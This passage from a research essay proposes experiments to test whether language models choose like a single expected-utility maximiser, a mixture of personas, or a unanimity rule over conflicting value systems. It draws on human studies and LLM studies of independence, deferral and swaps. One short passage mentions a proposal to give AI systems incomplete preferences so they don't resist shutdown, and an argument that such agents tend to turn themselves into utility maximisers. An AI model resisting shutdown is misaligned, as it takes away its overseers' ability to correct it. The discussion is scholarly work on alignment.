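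Lin also shows that this uniqueness can fail when preferences depart from expected utility. For one family of preferences that violate independence, different distributions can produce identical choices when there are four or more prizes. An experimenter who wants to recover persona weights from lotteries should therefore test independence first.

### The weak test and the strong test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid compare two ways of testing independence when choices are noisy. The weak paired-choice test checks whether P(A,B) equals P(C,D). The strong test checks only whether the majority stays on the same side, meaning that P(A,B) is at least 1/2 exactly when P(C,D) is.

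The weak test is fair if the noise is in the utility function, because linearity then holds, but it is biased if the noise is additive. A softmax agent whose choice probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65 after mixing fails the test and appears to show the common ratio effect, even though it has an ordinary expected-utility function. The strong test avoids this error because, with symmetric noise, the agent chooses an option more than half the time exactly when its expected utility is higher, and mixing can't change which option that is. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test is unbiased for a broad range of models, including some in which the agent misperceives probabilities, as long as those errors are symmetric.

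The evidence on people depends heavily on which test is used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reanalysed 143 experiments from an earlier survey. On average, 67% of participants chose A over B and 48% chose C over D. The weak test detects a common ratio effect in 79% of the experiments. The strong test detects it in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. Additive noise alone could therefore account for nearly half of the weak test's positive results, but the effect is still common under the strong test.

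Researchers dispute whether even the strong test is fair. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that a population of expected-utility maximisers could produce almost any of these results if their errors differ enough between the two choices. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A and C, and the rest prefer B and D. If nobody makes a mistake on the first choice, 67% choose A. If those who prefer C choose at random on the second choice, while the others still choose D, only about 33% choose C.

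Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test allowing for so much noise can hardly ever reject expected utility. They simulated an agent that distorts probabilities and thus violates independence. The permissive criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727. This result is a good argument against using the permissive criterion as a general standard, but it doesn't show that real errors are symmetric. With a language model, an experimenter can measure each persona's errors instead of making assumptions about them.

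### Noisy personas can swap the majority

Suppose three equally weighted personas each have their own softmax noise. Two favour x with log-odds of 3, and the third favours y with log-odds of 9. We then mix x and y with a common lottery, leaving a weight of 0.2 on each original option.

| Pair | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
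| Mixed at a weight of 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The mixture of personas fails the strong test, even though each persona has a single expected-utility function and still chooses its preferred option more than half the time after mixing with the common lottery. On the original pair, each persona almost always chooses its preferred option, so the overall result depends on how many personas favour each one. After mixing, the two mild supporters' choices become close to random, while the strong opponent still chooses fairly consistently. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's results don't cover this case because the differences between the personas are not symmetric.

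An experimenter who measured the personas only on the original pair would predict 0.64 for both rows and wrongly reject the mixture. The experimenter can avoid this by also presenting the mixed pairs to every persona and averaging those answers with the weights estimated from the original pairs.

Decisive pairs are safer. If a mixture of five or fewer equally weighted personas picks x at least 90% of the time, each persona must pick x at least half the time. None of them favours y, so softmax noise can't reverse the majority.

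### Levi's reading of the Allais choices

Even a clear reversal can be consistent with independence. In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, Isaac Levi (1986) held that disputed questions should stay open until inquiry resolves them, and he applied this to values as well as beliefs. An agent with an unresolved conflict of values may then have no single ordering of its options. Helzner explains that this view accommodates the Allais choices without violating independence, because it drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two options.

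For example, the two utility functions in the earlier table disagree about A and B, and also about C and D. An agent that holds both functions has no preference within either pair, so it has to choose on some other basis. It might take A because A can't leave it with nothing. That reason doesn't apply to C and D, which both probably pay nothing, so it might take D for the larger prize. Choosing A and D is contradictory only if both choices express preferences.

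Levi's account needs some rule for choosing when the utility functions disagree, and that rule may have problems of its own. The philosopher Katie Steele discusses a two-stage rule of this sort for uncertain beliefs in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*. She finds it very plausible but argues that it gives up more of expected utility theory than just a complete ordering.

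Some rules for resolving a conflict of values would produce firm choices that violate independence. *Cautious expected utility and the certainty effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with several utility functions. For each function, the agent finds the sure sum that would be as good as the lottery, and it values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every function, so this rule penalises only risky options. A language model that settled forced choices this way would look decisive on pairs where its value systems conflict, and would fail both the core agreement check and the independence check.

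On Levi's reading, the independence check is a fair test of unanimity only on pairs where the variants agree, because the unanimity rule fixes the choice only on those pairs. On a disputed pair, a model with unanimity structure can reverse, favouring one option 70% of the time before mixing and 30% after. An experimenter should therefore analyse the disputed pairs separately.

Reversals confined to the disputed pairs would be interesting evidence for unanimity, since softmax noise predicts none and a persona mixture predicts only those that its noisy personas produce. But distorted probabilities could create the same pattern. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested one plausible distortion on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced a common ratio effect, and in all of those the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. A cautious persona and a bold one are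 also most likely to disagree when the two values are this close.

### A two-step design

The following proposed design for language models uses the strong test to examine independence and the weak test to examine the type of noise.

1. Choose pairs that the unconditioned model decides, and note which of them the variants agree on. Add some disputed pairs for comparison.
2. Mix both options in each pair with "nothing happens", leaving weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on the originals.
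3. Put the original and mixed pairs to the unconditioned model and every variant, in both presentation orders.
4. Apply the strong test to the agreed pairs. If the model switches sides, it violates independence, and the set of variants can't explain its choices through unanimity.
5. If the model keeps its side, apply the weak test and compare the size of any fall with the predictions below.

| Weight on the original options | Softmax noise | Random expected utility | Distorted probabilities |
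|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | May fall below 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.95 | May fall below 0.5 |

Unanimity has no column because it is a rule about preferences. Taken strictly, it predicts that agreed pairs stay decisive. But a model could follow the rule and still make more errors as the gaps shrink, so its choice probabilities would fall much as softmax predicts. Requiring every decisive choice to stay decisive would therefore be too strict. The experimenter can use the fall in the second step to interpret the result of the first. If the fall matches softmax noise, an undecided mixed pair is no evidence of a conflict between value systems.

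Twenty trials are enough to distinguish the extremes in the bottom row. A model whose true probability stays at 0.95 will usually pick its preferred option at least 18 times in 20, but a model that has dropped to 0.65 does so only about 1% of the time. The strong test needs more data, because a model at 0.65 has about a 13% chance of picking its preferred option in half or fewer of 20 trials. With 100 trials, this chance falls to about 0.2%.

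A second common outcome makes the design more powerful. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of how AI systems can learn people's preferences, offers A against B, C against D, and A against a third gamble, B′. With the numbers used here, B′ gives a 20% chance of $4,000, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. This is B mixed with a sure $3,000 rather than with nothing, and the same mixture leaves A as a sure $3,000.

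Both mixtures shrink the utility gap to a quarter of its original size, so softmax noise predicts that P(A,B′) and P(C,D) will be equal. Random expected utility also predicts this. An experimenter can therefore compare the two probabilities directly, without the bias that affects the weak test on A, B, C and D. In people the probabilities often differ, which economists call the common consequence effect. Testing three versions of each of 80 pairs on six variants plus the unconditioned model, with 100 trials each, would need 168,000 answers.

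An experimenter could also run the design in reverse on undecided pairs, starting with a 20% chance of x against a 20% chance of y and raising both chances to 100%. If the model has one utility function and is undecided only because x and y are close in utility, a choice probability of 0.65 should rise to 0.95. The model should stay undecided if value systems conflict on the pair, as it would under an error-free persona mixture.

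### What the tests on language models found

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested independence in several families of language models, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. They asked each model to choose between two options, then mixed both with a third and asked again. The independence score was the share of cases in which the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not.

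This is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences than it seems. In the independence test, Tak and colleagues prompted each model with the goal of maximising its monetary gain. One sample question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Every utility function that increases with money ranks these the same way, so a model needs only to follow the instruction and recognise that $30 is more than $20. The instruction also turns each model into a money-maximising variant, whose results may not carry over to the unconditioned model. They also had the models give their most likely answer every time, so their data can't support a weak test either.

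Mazeika and colleagues consider a related condition, that a model's utility for a lottery should equal the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that they found larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms. This finding supports independence but can't show whether a model has one value system or several, because a weighted average of expected-utility functions is itself an expected-utility function.

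Other evidence is less favourable. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct valued gambles over three fixed prizes. Each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are the prizes. Under expected utility, gambles of equal value lie on parallel straight lines, because mixing two gambles with a common third shortens the line between them without changing its direction. The model's preferences fitted neither this pattern nor cumulative prospect theory, the leading account of how people distort probabilities. Gemma 2 is old and fairly small, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

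Some studies that report on "independence" test independence of irrelevant alternatives rather than the independence axiom of expected utility. Under the first axiom (the menu axiom), adding a third option to the menu should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The second concerns mixing a third lottery into both options. Buchanan and Foster tested the menu axiom in twelve models, and it was among the axioms the models satisfied least well. Softmax noise on expected utility satisfies the menu axiom but violates linearity, whereas an error-free persona mixture satisfies linearity but can violate the menu axiom, as in the earlier example of the politician and the tax cuts. Buchanan and Foster's result is therefore evidence against softmax noise, but it leaves open whether a model's decisive choices survive mixing.

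### When a model misreads the probabilities

All of these predictions assume that the model uses the stated probabilities. Suppose instead that it values each lottery at its expected dollar payoff but treats 80% as 69%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26%. It would value B at $2,760, so it would choose the sure $3,000. It would value C at $870 and D at $1,040, so it would choose D. These choices form the Allais pattern, but they result from misreading the probabilities while applying the same simple utility function throughout.

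Tak and colleagues estimated such distortions in Qwen3-4B by finding the guaranteed sums that the model treated as equivalent to gambles. With reasoning on and no emotional prompt, it used probabilities almost exactly as stated. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it gave little weight even to high probabilities of winning. A steering vector for fear had a milder effect, mainly on small and moderate probabilities.

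The unconditioned model may therefore pass an independence test that some of its variants fail. A frightened persona that distorts probabilities does not maximise expected utility, so it may agree with the other variants on a pair of options but disagree once both are mixed with a common lottery. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and checking consistency within that role, since answers from different roles need not be consistent. For the unanimity check, each variant should pass the strong test itself before its answers count towards agreement.

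Experimenters can also word the mixed pair so that misreading matters less. The prompt could present the choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000 in two stages. It would explain that the model has a 75% chance of receiving nothing and will otherwise receive whichever option it chooses now, $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. The 80% chance then appears in both the original and the mixed question, so misreading it should affect both in the same way. If the model reverses its choice only when the prompt states the combined probabilities, misreading is the likely cause. If it reverses under both wordings, the common lottery itself is affecting the choice, which violates independence.

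## What does the model do when it does not have to choose?

An experimenter can learn more by letting the model decline to choose, because a forced choice hides the main difference between a persona mixture and a unanimity rule. In a persona mixture, whichever persona answers has its own ranking, so the model still picks a favourite when the personas disagree about a pair of options, and how often it picks each option depends on the personas' weights. A unanimity rule doesn't rank such a pair, so a forced answer has to come from a tie-breaker.

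A mixture of personas limits how often the model can decline to choose. One persona produces each answer, so the rate at which the model declines, like its choice probability, is a weighted average over the personas and can't exceed the highest rate among them. Suppose six variants disagree about a pair, but each chooses firmly and declines in at most 5% of trials. Any mixture of them then also declines in at most 5% of trials. If the unconditioned model declines in 60%, no mixture of those variants fits, but a unanimity rule would explain the result.

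The four designs below build on this. They are still only proposals for testing unanimity in language models, though related experiments exist. Economists have run deferral experiments on people, and one study has offered language models extra answers but did not compare them with personas.

### Two ways of not choosing

The simplest design adds "equally good" and "cannot decide" to the usual answers, "A" and "B". Both are needed to separate indifference from conflict, a distinction that *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formalizes. The paper describes a person with several priorities, each with its own utility function. If a runaway trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, strong priorities favor opposite outcomes, so the person is conflicted. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority strongly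 favors either outcome, so the person is indifferent.

To tell the two apart, Flanigan and Si add up the evidence on each side separately, with a weight ω_j for each priority:

support for x = Σ ω_j × max(u_j(x) − u_j(y), 0)

support for y = Σ ω_j × max(u_j(y) − u_j(x), 0).

Suppose two priorities, each with a weight of 0.5, favour opposite options by 6 points. Each option then has a total of 3, so there is a lot of evidence on each side. If the priorities favour opposite options by only 0.1, each total is 0.05. A single utility function that averages the priorities can't distinguish these cases, because the gap between the options is zero in both.

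This is less strict than a unanimity rule, because a strong priority can outweigh a weak one. Flanigan and Si also did not test language models. Their evidence that people can report conflict comes partly from 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney. In these interviews, 18 people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as reasoning back and forth. In simulations, allowing reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities.

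For a language model, the predictions are as follows. The single-utility column assumes that the model averages the variants' values.

| Pair | Single utility | Persona mixture | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants firmly pick x | x | x | x |
| All variants find the options about equal | Equally good | Equally good | Equally good |
| Variants firmly disagree, and the average gap is near zero | Equally good | x or y, at rates set by the weights | Cannot decide |
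| Variants firmly disagree, but the average gap favours x strongly | x | x or y, at rates set by the weights | Cannot decide |

The last row is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the model using the two new labels correctly. Where the labels matter, we can check them by adding a sweetener to one option, which should turn "equally good" into a firm choice.

An experimenter can also measure indifference without an explicit "indifferent" label, by letting subjects choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people do this with 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function with at least one tie, and typically more than three. An experimenter could let a language model do the same and toss a coin to decide between the options it picks. But a model that can't compare two options might also pick both,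 so the experiment would still need a separate response for that case.

### What models do with the extra answers

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 language models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and gave one of the two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. They were then given 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The Llama models mostly kept choosing, but versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

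The models' forced answers to the abstract questions poorly predicted their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the ranking of values from forced abstract comparisons and the ranking from forced choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the model decline abstract comparisons and ranked the values using only the comparisons it decided.

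A unanimity rule predicts this if the freely decided comparisons are the ones on which the model's value systems agree. A single noisy utility function predicts it too, because the comparisons the model declines to decide would be near-ties. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many had decided too few dilemmas to give a reliable ranking, so the fall does not necessarily mean that their values were incoherent.

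"Depends" is also a poor measure of conflict, because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, even for an agent that can rank every concrete outcome. The dilemmas are a fairer test because they supply the details of the case.

A model might also have conflicting values and fail to report them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise incomparability when it follows from preferences stated in the prompt. They gave four models an agent's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles, A or B, the agent would prefer. A is at least as good as B if each item in B can be paired with its own item in A that the agent likes at least as much. If A doesn't meet this condition against B, and B doesn't meet it against A, the ranking doesn't settle the question.

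Suppose an agent ranks an apple above a banana, a banana above a cherry and a cherry above a date, and is asked whether it prefers the apple and the date or the banana and the cherry. If the four items are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first pair is worth more, by 11 to 5. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second pair is worth more, by 17 to 11. Both sets of values fit the ranking, so the right answer is "can't decide". When values simply add up, the matching test is a unanimity rule with one utility function for every set of positive values that fits the ranking.

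With a complete ranking and no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B never gave that answer in the incomparable cases, and GPT-5.2 gave it in 17% of them. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. All four answered every comparable case correctly, so they had understood the rankings.

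These preferences belonged to an imaginary agent, so the result is not direct evidence about the models' own preferences. But it does weaken one possible argument against unanimity, because a model that never answers "cannot decide" may have no conflicts, or it may settle them with a shortcut. A shortcut such as "take the bundle with the best item" also produces firm, transitive choices, so a model that always settled its own conflicts this way would fail the core agreement check.

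### Indecision or trained caution?

The opposite mistake is to treat every refusal to choose as indecision. Developers train chat models to avoid taking sides on some controversial questions, and a model may say "cannot decide" only because of that training. The Assistant may be more cautious than the variants, because a persona prompt such as "You are Joe Biden" invites opinions that the Assistant would withhold. This caution could push the unconditioned model above the mixture's limit even without a conflict between value systems.

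Giving a model the option to abstain can make it abstain even when the question has an answer. In another task by Hosseini and colleagues, the prompt listed comparisons between pairs of items, and the model had to work out whether one item beat another. When the models could answer freely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised that two items were incomparable. Adding the option "not enough information to decide" made all four models nearly perfect on incomparable pairs, but it cut Claude's accuracy from 100% to 33% on pairs that did have an answer.

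An experimenter can separate caution from indecision by varying the topic and the variants' agreement independently.

| | Variants agree | Variants disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive topic** | Caution predicts declining, indecision predicts choosing | Both predict declining |
| **Harmless topic** | Both predict choosing | Caution predicts choosing, indecision predicts declining |

Only two of the four cells are informative. A choice between a peaceful election and a violent one would fit the top left, since almost any persona prefers the peaceful one. A choice between a week of hiking and a week of museums could fit the bottom right. If the model declines mostly on sensitive topics, whether or not its variants agree, we can learn little about its value systems from its abstentions. The same is true if it declines nearly everything, as the Mistral models did in the dilemmas.

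It also helps to give the model the same pairs with and without the option to decline. Suppose the model declines to choose between x and y in 80% of trials, but when it has to choose, it picks x in 95% of trials, whichever option comes first. It probably has a preference that it avoids stating, although a tie-breaker that consistently favours x could have the same effect. If its forced answers split evenly, a hidden preference is unlikely.

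Mahajan and colleagues ran the dilemmas both with and without the option to decline and published their data, so a rough version of this comparison is already possible. For each model, someone could check whether its ranking of values predicts its forced choices less well on the dilemmas it declined than on those it decided. If the ranking predicts both equally well, the abstentions probably reflected caution. However, the models answered without random sampling, so the data can't be used to measure how firm any single choice was.

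### Paying to put off the choice

Another way to filter out empty abstentions is to charge for them. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports the human experiment closest to the design needed for a language model. It showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. People could answer "I'm not choosing now" to any menu. At the end, the computer drew one of the 75 decisions for payment. Anyone who had deferred that decision had to make it then, without new information, and paid a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents.

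In each of the five rounds, 15% to 16% of people deferred at least once, while the share who violated transitivity fell with practice, from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou connect this with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information might remove, and assertive incompleteness, where "these can't be ranked" is the final answer.

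The counts for individual menus support this reading less well. People deferred 486 times in all, 192 of them on a single pair of lotteries. That pair was made by taking another pair in the experiment and mixing each lottery half and half with a prize of nothing. Mixing with a common lottery can't create or remove a conflict between expected-utility functions, yet people deferred on the original pair only 59 times. The mixed pair had awkward probabilities, such as 62.5%, and half the expected prize, so much of the extra deferral probably came from avoiding effort. The fee for deferring also averaged less than a penny, because each decision had only a 1 in 75 chance of counting.

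Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods instead of lotteries. People chose from all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could defer for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Of those who could defer, 35% did so at least once, on about 12 menus on average.

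People who could defer also chose more consistently, with 71% never contradicting themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who also never contradicted themselves, which left 61% for people who could defer and 57% for those who had to choose.

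Among the most indecisive third of people, as measured by a questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer and only 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. Forcing a choice therefore seems to create inconsistency mainly in people who struggle to decide. A further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference between the forced and unforced groups. Researchers can easily test a language model for the same effect by checking whether its intransitive choices mostly involve pairs that it would have declined.

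A fee for postponing a choice can also rule out indifference as the reason for waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked people to choose between committing now to either a lottery or a sum of cash and keeping both options open for a week. Committing earned a small bonus, so waiting meant giving it up. Someone who values the lottery and the cash equally should commit, because either one with the bonus is better than either one without it. Someone who can't compare them may still wait, since a small bonus on the cash doesn't make it better than the lottery. They concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. An earlier paper with a similar design, *Are preferences incomplete?*, found some incompleteness in two thirds of the people whose choices fitted its theory, and an average measure of incompleteness of about 17%.

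The main weakness of these designs is that people might wait because they hope to learn something. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, instead estimated people's preferences from their answers and paid them according to the estimates, not the answers. In their experiment, 39% of people expressed incomplete preferences. The level was about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs and when the probabilities were objective, so most of the incompleteness seems to come from imprecise tastes rather than doubts about the odds. Incompleteness from tastes is the relevant kind here because the value systems in a unanimity rule differ in their utilities.

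Someone who refuses to pay for a randomising device doesn't necessarily prefer one of the options. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose between a lottery and a bet with unknown odds, or have a randomising device choose for them. About half used the device more than once, in a pattern that complete preferences could not explain. In a follow-up experiment, half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, and about a third always were. Wanting the device doesn't prove a conflict either, since Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, trace deliberate randomisation to indifference and hedging as well as incomplete preferences.

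A language model has no money to lose, so the penalty for postponing the choice has to be a worse outcome. The experimenter could offer x now, y now, or a later choice between slightly worse versions of both, and should tell the model in the prompt that no new information will arrive in the meantime.

The fee should be large enough that a single noisy utility function can't justify paying it. If two options differ in utility by g, a softmax model picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^g), so an immediate choice costs it an average of

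g / (1 + e^g).

This loss is never more than 0.28, so a perfectly accurate later choice could be worth at most that much. Suppose the model prefers an option without the fee to the same option with the fee 90% of the time. The fee then lowers an option's value by 2.2 on the same scale, about eight times the maximum benefit of deferring. When two options are exactly tied, such a model would defer only about 5% of the time, by mistake. A persona with a firm favourite also has no reason to pay the fee, especially if a different persona might make the later choice.

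Frequent deferral on disputed pairs, despite a fee of this size, would therefore count against both rivals. Rare deferral would not count against a unanimity rule, because the rule permits deferral without requiring it. The experimenter should also include some menus with only one option. In the first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who deferred when offered only one headset. A language model that defers on such menus is probably responding to the wording of the offer.

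### Keeping what it already holds

In a third design, the prompt tells the model that it has x and may swap it for y. In a separate conversation, the model has y and may swap it for x. The useful measure is

R = P(keeps x when it has x) + P(keeps y when it has y).

A persona mixture gives R = 1 if the personas don't favour whatever they hold, because the personas that keep x are the same ones that would give up y. The same is true of a single utility function that doesn't favour what the model holds. If a model swaps only when all its value systems approve, and they disagree about x and y, it will keep x in one conversation and y in the other, so R = 2.

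Inertia can produce the same pattern. If holding an option adds 3 to its log-odds, a softmax model that values x and y equally will keep what it has 95% of the time, and R will be 1.9. Experimenters can check for inertia by offering the model an improved version of the option it already holds. A model with that much inertia will accept an improvement worth 2.2 in log-odds only 31% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, it should always accept, because the improved version is better under every value system.

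The veto comes from treating incomplete preferences as those of a committee. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of two friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth once argued that a committee like this could be a stable agent, since nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades. He and Lorell now argue that it has a reason to change.

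Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the friends have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If John gives up his veto in the first situation and David his in the second, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. If the two situations are not equally likely, the contract can include a random element to compensate.

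The contract in effect completes their preferences, ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to turn itself into a utility maximiser whenever it prefers one option to another but finds both incomparable with a third. A sweetener test checks for the same pattern. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, and if training rewards success over many trades, unanimity structure may not survive in capable models. They admit that their argument is informal. It assumes, for example, that the committee members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

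They were criticizing a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hoped to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley objects that the veto rule is only one possible policy for an agent with incomplete preferences. In the pizza example, if the friends accepted every swap that they didn't jointly oppose, they would get anchovy in the first situation and pepperoni in the second, as they would under the contract. They can therefore get the same gain by dropping the veto, without ranking anchovy against the other two.

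If the friends accept every such swap, they could go from pepperoni to anchovy and then from anchovy to mushroom, which they both like less than pepperoni. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything they both consider worse than that. Someone on Wentworth and Lorell's side might reply that an agent with this rule behaves much like a utility maximiser. That may be true within a single series of offers, but the agent's choices between anchovy and mushroom will still depend on what it held earlier, unlike those of an agent with one fixed ranking.

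Thornley's point means that the swap design tests a policy as well as a preference. If R is near 2 on disputed pairs and the model accepts improvements, that is good evidence for a unanimity rule with a veto. If R is near 1, the model might have a complete ranking, or it might follow a unanimity rule and settle undecided swaps at random. R will be near 0 if the model accepts every swap on which its value systems conflict.

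### Several questions in one conversation

The designs so far start a new conversation for each question. Asking several questions in the same conversation tests the persona mixture more directly, because the persona that answers one question should also answer the next.

Take the three equally weighted variants from the earlier worked example, which pick x over y with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. Suppose they pick v over w, in a second pair, with the same three probabilities. In separate conversations, the mixture picks x 67% of the time and v 67% of the time. Within one conversation, the first answer is evidence about which persona is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of persona k after the answer "x" is

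w_k × P_k(x,y) / P(x,y).

The answer "y" raises the third persona's weight from 0.33 to 0.90, and the answer "x" lowers it to 0.05. This changes the prediction for the second pair.

| First answer | Persona mixture: chance of picking v | Unanimity with a fresh random tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.91 | Unchanged |
| y | 0.19 | Unchanged |

Softmax noise also predicts no change, because each answer has its own independent error.

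In an ordinary language model, the persona persists only through the text of the conversation, so what the model does next depends on that text. The random draw happens when the model samples its answer. An experimenter can therefore write the first answer into the conversation instead of waiting for the model to produce it, which makes both rows of the table easy to measure.

A model may try to be consistent with its earlier answers without having adopted any persona. If it has just chosen the cheaper of two phones, it may choose the cheaper of two cars because the questions look alike. A better test uses choices on unrelated subjects that are correlated across the measured variants. Suppose the variants that prefer hiking to museums also prefer a smaller, certain payment to a larger, risky one. If the model is a mixture of personas, its answer about holidays should shift its answer about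 money, whereas a general habit of consistency gives no reason to expect this.

Linked answers would not refute unanimity on their own, because a model might settle a conflict once and then stick to that decision for the rest of the conversation. Adding an option to decline would help distinguish unanimity from a persona mixture. A persona mixture should give linked answers and rarely decline, while a model with unanimity structure should decline often when it can, even if its forced answers are linked.

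The pizza swaps provide a short test of whether a persona persists. The experimenter tells the model that it has pepperoni and offers anchovy, then offers mushroom if the model accepts. This example assumes that the model is an equal mixture of John and David, who both always follow their own rankings. If the model draws a new persona for each offer, David accepts the anchovy half the time and John then accepts the mushroom half the time, so the model ends up with mushroom in 25% of conversations. If the first persona stays, the model never ends up with mushroom, because John refuses the anchovy and David refuses the mushroom. A committee with vetoes never ends up with mushroom either, but it never accepts the anchovy, whereas a persistent mixture accepts it in half of the conversations.
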